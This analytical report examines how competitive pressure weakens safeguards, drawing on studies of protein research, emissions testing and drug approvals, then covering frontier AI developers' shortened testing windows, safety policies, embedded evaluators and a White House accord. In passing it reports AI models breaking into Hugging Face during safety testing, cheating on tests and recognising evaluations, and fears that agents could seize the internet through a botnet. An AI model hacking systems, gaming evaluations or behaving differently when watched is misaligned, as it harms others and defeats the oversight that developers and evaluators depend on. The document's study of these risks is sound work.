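Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit, so a careful team risks being beaten to publication. The archive is useful for studying the effects of this because it records the dates of each project's stages, how well each structure fits the experimental data, and how fine a level of detail the experiment could detect. That level of detail doesn't depend on how well the paper is written.

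Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to compare more and less tempting projects. They estimated each structure's potential from facts that scientists would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, then compared structures at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race that the researchers could identify. They were also finished more than two months faster and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large difference.

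Controlling for complexity, in case important proteins are simply harder to work on, barely changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, whose scientists receive government funding to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker among these groups, as one would expect if competition was part of the cause, whereas difficulty should affect them just as much as other scientists.

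Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. Unlike the two-player race, it compared different levels of competition, by randomly varying how much competition scientists from several fields believed a project faced. Those who believed it was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is the most direct evidence in this section that competition itself reduces care, and it comes from professionals dealing with their own kind of work. But it is still a survey, and scientists may behave differently when they could lose a year's work to a real rival.

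In a separate study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that papers from teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals. Many of the models in the previous section give the loser nothing, but scientists seem to rush even when the winner's advantage is much smaller.

The costs of this rush support part of the small-delay claim. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by depositing better versions, but improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent $2.3–6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971, or roughly 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments at about $120,000 each. With other assumptions about the cost of an experiment, the range widens to $1.5–8.8 billion. They conclude that it would be cheaper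 for the first team to slow down and work carefully.

But the first team usually doesn't pay for the second experiment. Early care can save time and money overall and still leave whoever takes it worse off, and proving that safeguards prevent rework will not persuade a company if someone else does the rework. The furniture shop has more reason to take care, since its own engineers would have to do any rework.

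### Garages that compete to be lenient

Competition can weaken a safeguard even when nobody gains from being first. Car owners in New York State must have their vehicles' emissions tested, usually at a private garage. The state fixes the price of the test, but garages can still compete for customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners are 11% less likely to return the following year to a garage that has failed their car, and a loyal customer's repairs can be worth far more to the garage than the test.

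Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. For each facility, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, or about 0.09 points after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars pass, a rise of 0.07 points means that one more in every hundred cars that should fail gets through. The first rival had roughly three times the effect of the average one, and the pass rate continued to rise up to about the sixth.

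The researchers did not catch any garage cheating, and busy streets with many garages may differ from quiet ones in ways that affect the results. So they checked whether the pattern appeared only where competition gave garages a reason and an opportunity to cheat.

| Comparison | Change in pass rate with more rivals nearby |
|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | Rises |
| Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No rise |
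| Cars from 1996–2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate | Rises by about 0.25 points per rival |
| Cars from 2001 onwards, under a stricter rule | Almost no change |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less | Almost no change |

The results for older and newer cars are the most useful. The test reads the car's computer, which stores faults and runs self-checks. A mechanic can erase the faults, but that also resets the self-checks. Cars from 2000 or earlier can pass with two incomplete self-checks, and newer ones with only one, which makes it harder to pass a faulty car by erasing its faults. This modest change to the rules seems to have removed nearly all of the effect of competition, although the garages had the same rivals and the same wish to keep their customers.

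New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no rivals nearby, they were stricter than established garages, with a pass rate almost one percentage point lower. But each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.22 percentage points more at new garages than at established ones. A new business in a crowded market has few regular customers, and 40% of the new garages closed within a year. This fits the earlier argument that a start-up with little to lose is under more pressure than an established company.

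Car makers seem to have faced a similar temptation. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared car makers' actual emissions with the strength of their competition, measured by market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. Fiercer competition went with more cheating. Volkswagen had fitted devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran, so laboratory tests were a poor guide to emissions on the road.

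When AI safeguards depend on outside testers, a developer that can choose and pay its own auditor is in much the same position as a car owner looking for a lenient garage. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar pattern in finance, where ratings of companies' bonds became more generous after a third rating agency entered the market. More auditors could shorten the wait for an AI safety audit, but they could also make the audit easier to pass unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor or checks the results.

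### Medicines approved near a deadline

Competition is only one cause of time pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, has no competitor but has deadlines. In 2008 it was committed to deciding on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn used these deadlines to study how decisions made close to a deadline turn out.

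KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that received more time and scrutiny. Easy cases may finish early and leave the more worrying drugs near the deadline, and the comparison can't rule out this explanation because reviewers do not choose at random which drugs to delay. The explanation is less convincing, though, because the worrying drugs are also the most likely to run past the deadline and so end up in the group that got more time.

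In a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals pile up just before the deadlines. Their results again suggested that time limits were related to drugs' safety after approval, but in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the analysis behind this second finding. The pile-up is good evidence that deadlines affect when reviewers decide. It is less certain that deadlines also make the decisions worse, and the drug studies deserve less weight here than the ones on proteins and emissions.

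Faster reviews also benefited patients. KFF Health News reports that the schedule helped cut the average review from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Patients got effective drugs more than a year sooner, and some may have survived because of it. A rise in later safety problems would therefore not prove that the deadlines did more harm than good. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that helps people while it is on sale, but it does little to justify a launch whose main benefit is beating a rival by a week.

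If the link is real, organisations that remove competitive pressure but keep a fixed launch date may find their testers just as rushed. A rival prompted the furniture shop's promise to launch in November, but the shop could have made the same promise to its own board or to an advertising agency.

### When competition improves quality

Competition also makes many products better, since a company that is likely to lose customers over poor quality has a good reason to improve it. Bennett and colleagues review studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more stock, so customers were more likely to find what they wanted. However, some studies of factories and other retailers found less stock where competition was stronger. Bennett and colleagues also cite research linking competition to more timely service and better health outcomes.

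Health is the closest of these examples to safety. A patient who receives bad treatment is also the customer, and may be able to go elsewhere or warn other people. The exhaust from a car is breathed by people other than the owner who gets the emissions certificate. In a sense, the lenient garages were also improving their service, since their customers wanted a pass. In both cases, competition gave customers more of what they could notice and cared about, which only sometimes included protection for others.

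Bennett and colleagues also cite a case in which competition led to dishonesty without much harm. Liver-transplant centres facing competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Because competing centres did the same, the order of the list hardly changed, and the effect on patients' health was negligible. The harm from skipping safety tests doesn't cancel out in this way. If two AI developers both skip a test for dangerous behaviour, neither gains much of a lead, but the public has two untested systems instead of one.

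### What made people less careful

People's care fell, or seemed to fall, in quite different circumstances.

| Setting | What people gained by being less careful | Who could see the poor quality | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player race | A better chance of a £2 prize | The rival, after each round | The player |
| Protein structures | Credit for publishing first | Other specialists | Scientists who had to repeat the work |
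| Emissions tests | Loyal customers | Usually only the garage | People who breathed the air |
| Drug reviews | A decision before the deadline | Often nobody until patients took the drug | Patients |

Hidden faults make carelessness easier, but it can occur without them. The Protein Data Bank publishes its quality scores, and scientists rushed anyway because journals and colleagues rewarded them for being first. Carelessness can also occur without a prize for being first, as it did at garages, which gain nothing by finishing a test before their neighbours do. In the three real settings, most of the harm fell on someone other than the person in a hurry. Researchers probably chose these fields because they suspected a problem, so the table doesn't show how common such problems are.

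People stayed more careful in cases such as the structural genomics groups and the tests that were harder to fake. They still had rivals, but those rivals had less influence on how they did the work.

Frontier developers plausibly face all of the worst conditions together: a reward for being first, faults that customers can't easily see, and harm that may fall on people who never used the product. Most adopters face a milder mix. The furniture shop's customers will notice right away if the assistant gets a delivery date wrong, and competition gives the shop a reason to fix it. They will probably never notice that the assistant stores their addresses, so the privacy review is easier to skip.

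## What frontier developers have done and written under competition

If competition weakens safeguards at frontier developers, their testing periods should get shorter and their safety policies more permissive. Both have changed since 2023, mostly in these directions. The companies give other reasons for some of the changes. In September 2026, some of them began trying to reduce competitive pressure together.

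### From six months to a few days

Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4 had six months in 2023. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving testers of its newer models days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this reckless and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Some researchers at the company also said it no longer tested rigorously for risks that had once been central to its safety work, such as help with making biological weapons.

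In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported a similar complaint from outside testers, some of whom were getting days with a model instead of weeks.

These reports are too different to show a clear trend. The 2025 figure covers one company, and Axios does not name the developers its testers complained about. A testing window also measures elapsed time, not how much work the testers did. Twenty people can do 100 days' work in a five-day week, but they can't rush a test whose steps have to happen in order, such as finding a weakness, waiting for the developer to fix it and then trying to get around the fix.

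A testing window can also make the testing look more thorough than it was. According to Axios, outside researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. If an evaluation takes 200,000 requests and the cap is 20,000 a day (both figures are invented), the evaluation takes ten days. In a five-day window, the researchers can finish only half of it, however many of them there are.

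Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, told Axios that outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies don't have to let them test unreleased models. Testers "have to stay on [the companies'] good side", so one who complains about getting five days may get none next time. The US government may get longer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that President Trump ordered a framework in June 2026 that would give the government up to thirty days with a model before release.

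Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks that release is no longer the most important time for safeguards. A capable model that doesn't behave as people intend can do harm before release, during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had just broken into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Giving outside testers more time just before release would not have prevented that break-in.

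### Whether automated tests make up for the lost time

OpenAI responded to the criticism in 2025 by saying that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing near-final versions of its models. Testing a near-final version lets testers start before the engineers have finished, but they may miss whatever the engineers change at the end.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, every frontier model goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. If no score passes its limit, the group may decide that the model needs no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", in which experts might try to misuse the model or an outside organisation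 might run a laboratory study. The rules set no minimum number of days for testing.

OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that came with the policy, that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. This is a fair point, because a company that releases a small improvement every month can't test each one for six months, and may not need to if little has changed.

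However, cutting the window from six months to a week removes about 96% of it, and automation speeds up some tests far more than others. A computer can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, but it can't make a biology experiment finish sooner. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in a post about its safety policy. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those results don't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results are still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies end.

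Models have also started to cheat more on tests and to recognise when someone is evaluating them, another weakness that Chan pointed out to Axios. OpenAI's reply is therefore convincing for frequent small updates and for dangers that thousands of quick questions can reveal, but much less convincing for biological weapons.

It is harder to say how much competition shortened the windows. City AM links the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies are "all in a rush". The technical advances that OpenAI mentions would probably have led to more frequent releases even without rivals, but they don't explain why each release had to follow so soon after the model was ready.

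### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's framework covers three areas where a model could be dangerous: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI itself. In each area, a model with "High" ability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and one with "Critical" ability could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development too.

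OpenAI also allows for the possibility that a rival won't be as careful. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this
- it judges that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
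- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

In several of the formal models, suspicion of a rival was enough to start a race. OpenAI's requirement for confirmation rules that out on paper. The company says its promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and this would probably work between two companies with the same clause. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI may then drop to 4. A rival with the same clause can't cite that drop as a reason to go below 3, because it would have to stay above 4.

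The clause protects less against a developer that has made no such promise. If a third company releases a comparable model at 1, the other two may drop to 2. The least careful company then sets the level for everyone, as the most reckless player did in Polborn's model.

The condition about overall risk makes more sense for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's model gains little if OpenAI removes its own filters. But if the danger is that a model acts harmfully on its own, each unguarded model adds to it. If two models each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and the accidents are unrelated, the chance of at least one accident is 19%. OpenAI plans for both kinds of danger elsewhere in the framework, but doesn't distinguish between them in this clause.

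Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions about safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this judgement, so the group could accept a weaker safeguard because similar models are already available, without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

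OpenAI may change or remove the clause. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to suit more capable models. The company was responding to the Hugging Face breach and the hacking ability of its coming model Astra, which it soon afterwards rated Critical, rather than to a careless rival. Who will apply the new rules is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

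### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed to make dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. The company required important safeguards to be ready before it launched new models, and even before it trained them.

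Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deliberately made launching a model depend on finishing its safeguards. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" because it gave employees who wanted to launch a model a reason to finish the safeguards quickly. The company thinks this worked. It developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it applied the third of its safety levels at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's announcement. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safeguards instead of undercutting them.

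The problem was with the higher levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined until it had a clearer idea of what such capable models would involve. It hoped that governments would by then help to put the safeguards in place. In February 2026 it decided that it might be unable to meet those levels alone. One example is protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research organisation, describes the necessary security as "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably need help from national security agencies.

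Anthropic therefore split its policy in two. One part contains the safeguards it plans to pursue whatever other companies do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to manage the risks adequately. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as not binding, and promises to grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it will report on the risks from its models and on the gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports.

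The gap reports make Anthropic more open. If it fell short of the old policy, it had a reason to interpret that policy generously, whereas the new one requires it to describe the shortfall. But the company can still launch a model after honestly reporting that it has decided to do without a safeguard.

What remains of Anthropic's old pause commitment depends on its competitors. Axios quotes the company's promise to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. If it is six months ahead and a safeguard takes two, it can wait and still be first. If it is one month ahead, it would lose its lead by waiting, and it no longer promises to wait, even though the model is just as dangerous. The promise therefore weakens as competitive pressure grows. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues,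 too, a leader cuts its precautions when a rival is close behind.

Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better, so a careful rival can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards rather than weaken them. But the promise doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying a model.

Competition is only part of Anthropic's explanation for the change. Its post gives three reasons: tests can't show clearly when a model has become dangerous, the political climate is hostile to regulation, and one company can't easily meet the higher requirements alone. Kaplan was blunter about competition when he described rivals as "blazing ahead." The RAND example supports the company's official account, because even a monopolist couldn't meet that standard yet, although it could have waited until meeting it became possible.

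Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which can be read in its favour or against it. A company that expects to break a promise should say so early, and Anthropic says it rejected the easier option of defining the higher levels so loosely that it could meet them. But a commitment to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts the company. Anthropic withdrew its commitment before anyone could find out whether it would keep it, or whether rivals would respond by slowing down. OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous.

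### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should limit how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gives two reasons for the change: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face breach convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

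Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have made good use of the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

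His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to what its employees have. The evaluators would check the training process as well as the finished model, report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

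One proposal is for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei writes that some forms of this are legally challenging and would need government support. This is probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

**Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

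Evaluators embedded throughout training can do much of their work while the engineers are still doing theirs, instead of having to learn everything about a model in the last few days before release. This addresses the short testing window without requiring the company to launch later. The evaluators might also catch a problem during an internal test, which is what Hobbhahn wants.

This is also the only step that Anthropic has promised to take alone. Amodei's essay is more consistent with the February policy than it first appears. In both, the company committed to openness and made any costly slowdown conditional on an agreement with others. By contrast, Gan's model suggests that even a lone slowdown would lower the risk somewhat if rivals are equally careful.

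Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This assurance makes pacing easier for companies to accept. But a limit on speed could also make it harder for challengers to catch up, which gives a leading company a commercial reason to favor it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei may sincerely believe in both the path and the risks, and investors who have read the warning have less reason to complain if the company slows down.

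In November 2026, Anthropic's rival OpenAI also began a pilot of embedded evaluation, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for on-site work, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. No law required the pilot, but Anthropic's example may not have been decisive, because OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside assessors after the Hugging Face breach.

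There has been much less progress on limiting the speed of AI development. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear that he wanted little more. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

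### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the accord's four layers of controls. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

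| Layer | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
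| Board committee | Overseeing the other layers and receiving the auditors' reports | First review meeting by 31 January 2027, if possible |

A joint agreement can help even if it requires little. When six rivals all hire auditors by the same date, none of them falls behind by doing so. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

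The accord also does not address the race itself. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and said the competition with China has no second place. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded that reducing the harm from AI would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making". Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reports.

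The external audit is the layer most likely to find problems that a company would prefer to overlook. But each company hires its own auditor, and a lenient auditor may be more likely to keep the contract, just as lenient garages kept their customers in New York. The board committee offers some protection, because it has to be independent and make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find.

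Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The audit will therefore not delay a launch unless the company chooses to wait for it. That makes the audit easy to fit into a race, but it also lets a company release a model before the audit is finished. If auditors get only a few days and a shared connection, as some outside testers did in July, they may have little to report.

### How much choice the companies had

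Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. The clearest example of a company being penalised for its restraint came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the government with models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics think the agreement leaves broad room for military use, according to Axios.

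Anthropic lost a major customer, and its refusal didn't stop the department from getting AI elsewhere. That supports the view that companies have little freedom. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, so the refusal also brought in some customers. The case is unusual because the public could see exactly what Anthropic had refused to do, whereas few people would download an app because its maker had tested it for six weeks instead of one.

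OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that a company can slow down under competition. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, and admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had no agreement with rivals to keep it from losing ground. However, the pause followed a serious public failure, and OpenAI may briefly have feared another breach more than falling behind. Its own framework also required it to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

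Some safeguards were missing for reasons that had little to do with the time available before a launch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "the awkward part". A company without rivals could have made the same mistake. Basu also cites a New York Times report that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the executives dismissed the warnings. The executives may have been too rushed to listen, or too confident.

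Competition is also a poor excuse for capping how many requests outside testers can send. A company that says it has no time for longer tests could still make the short ones more productive by letting testers send more requests during the same five days. This would use computing power but would not delay the launch.

Tegmark told Axios that the race might never have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thinks they all gave in to the incentives, and that Anthropic is the most striking example because it talked so much about safety.

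The companies probably don't share the blame equally. Amodei says that Anthropic has long argued for well-considered regulation, and points to his 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Anthropic also credits voluntary policies like its own with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But Amodei and his co-founders, who hoped to show that a careful company could succeed, also created another strong competitor, and its success gave rivals one more reason to hurry.

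The companies can't undo the race just by asking for rules, even if Tegmark is right about the past. In September 2026 the head of one frontier developer publicly asked the government to help limit speed, and the president promised not to limit it. The companies could still have written their own limit into the accord, subject to competition law, or each could have promised its auditor enough time to finish before a launch. Competition makes a long pause expensive for any one company, but it doesn't explain why six companies that had agreed to hire auditors left out a finishing date.

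## Cases of waiting, launching first and failing

A company that cuts testing short to launch sooner is betting that the time saved will be worth something. Since 2022, some AI companies have held models back and others have hurried them out, so there is now a record of how a few such bets turned out. The record covers only famous companies, and it probably omits start-ups that waited and then ran out of money. It also can't show how the same companies would have done with different launch dates.

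### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not yet opened it to everyone when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting about two weeks later, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". They worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. According to Gizmodo, they also said that start-ups have little to lose, whereas a chatbot's mistakes could put people off Google's more trusted products. This matches the formal models, in which a firm with an existing business to protect has less reason to skip safeguards.

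Google's caution lasted less than two months. It announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and the promotional material included a wrong answer about a space telescope, the kind of mistake the executives had feared. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Mollman (2023) reports that employees soon questioned Pichai about the company's plans after this "demoralizing" demonstration. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

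Being late does not seem to have done Google lasting damage. Gemini, Bard's successor, had 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) puts the gain over twelve months at 350 million. Google's search revenue rose 12% in a year, to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although many people had expected chatbots to take business from its search engine. Google and Anthropic both held a chatbot back in 2022, and Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) argues that the future of large language models now lies between them.

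Google could recover from being late, though. It owns its search engine, phone software, data centres and chips, so it can put Gemini in front of people who never looked for a chatbot. A start-up 16 weeks behind might not have recovered.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic was a start-up with roughly 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* describes how Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Claude followed in March 2023.

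In a February 2026 interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said he had held Claude back because he feared that releasing it would start an arms race with other companies and leave too little time to build the technology safely.

The race began anyway, and Anthropic may have helped to start it. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022 and encouraged its leaders to release ChatGPT quickly. If that is right, OpenAI hurried because it suspected a launch by a rival that had already decided to wait. Suspicion has the same effect in several of the formal models. Anthropic's decision to wait was private, so it could hardly have reassured anyone.

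Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive", and Perrigo thinks it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But many people who work on AI safety took it as a sign that the company meant what it said, which gave Amodei more credibility when he warned politicians about the risks. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that waiting was probably right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion by the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion. In November, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Pejic also puts Anthropic's share of business spending on access to language models at 55%, almost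 double OpenAI's. That estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but the revenue figures also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* attributes the growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic first released in 2025, so it would be wrong to credit the wait for this success. The company found a market where ChatGPT's early lead mattered little. Claude is still a distant third among ordinary users, where that lead mattered more.

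The wait probably cost Anthropic billions, but the loss wasn't fatal, and the company still overtook the rival that had launched first. This matters for the claim about competitive pressure, because executives who say they have no choice usually mean more than that the alternative is expensive.

### Nine weeks with Mythos

Anthropic's second well-known wait concerned the capabilities of Claude Mythos. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to use the model to secure important software (Anthropic, 2026).

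Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before such abilities became common. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

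Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It had added filters for dangerous topics in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic, a less capable model answers questions that touch on certain subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company moved from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to a general release. This could mean that the original warning was exaggerated, or that Anthropic used the time well. The second reading has some support, since the public version came with filters and the partners had nine weeks to look for flaws.

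A much longer wait would have been less useful, because holding back a model protects the world's software only while no one else offers an equally capable one. Anthropic had about a month before a competitor caught up. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos by early May, so a longer wait would have needed OpenAI's cooperation.

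There is no sign that the nine weeks hurt Anthropic's business. Its prospectus gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it from the third quarter, just after the public launch. Anthropic might have earned more by launching in April, but the restricted release brought a lot of attention, and some partners were very large companies that could become customers.

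Anthropic's release of Mythos is a better example for other companies than its handling of Claude in 2022, because it restricted access without stopping all use. A staged release lets a developer learn from a few careful users and still be seen as first. It suits a model that businesses want for specialised work. A consumer app that spreads by word of mouth would lose more if only a dozen organisations could use it.

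### Bing's head start

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, using a new OpenAI model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year.

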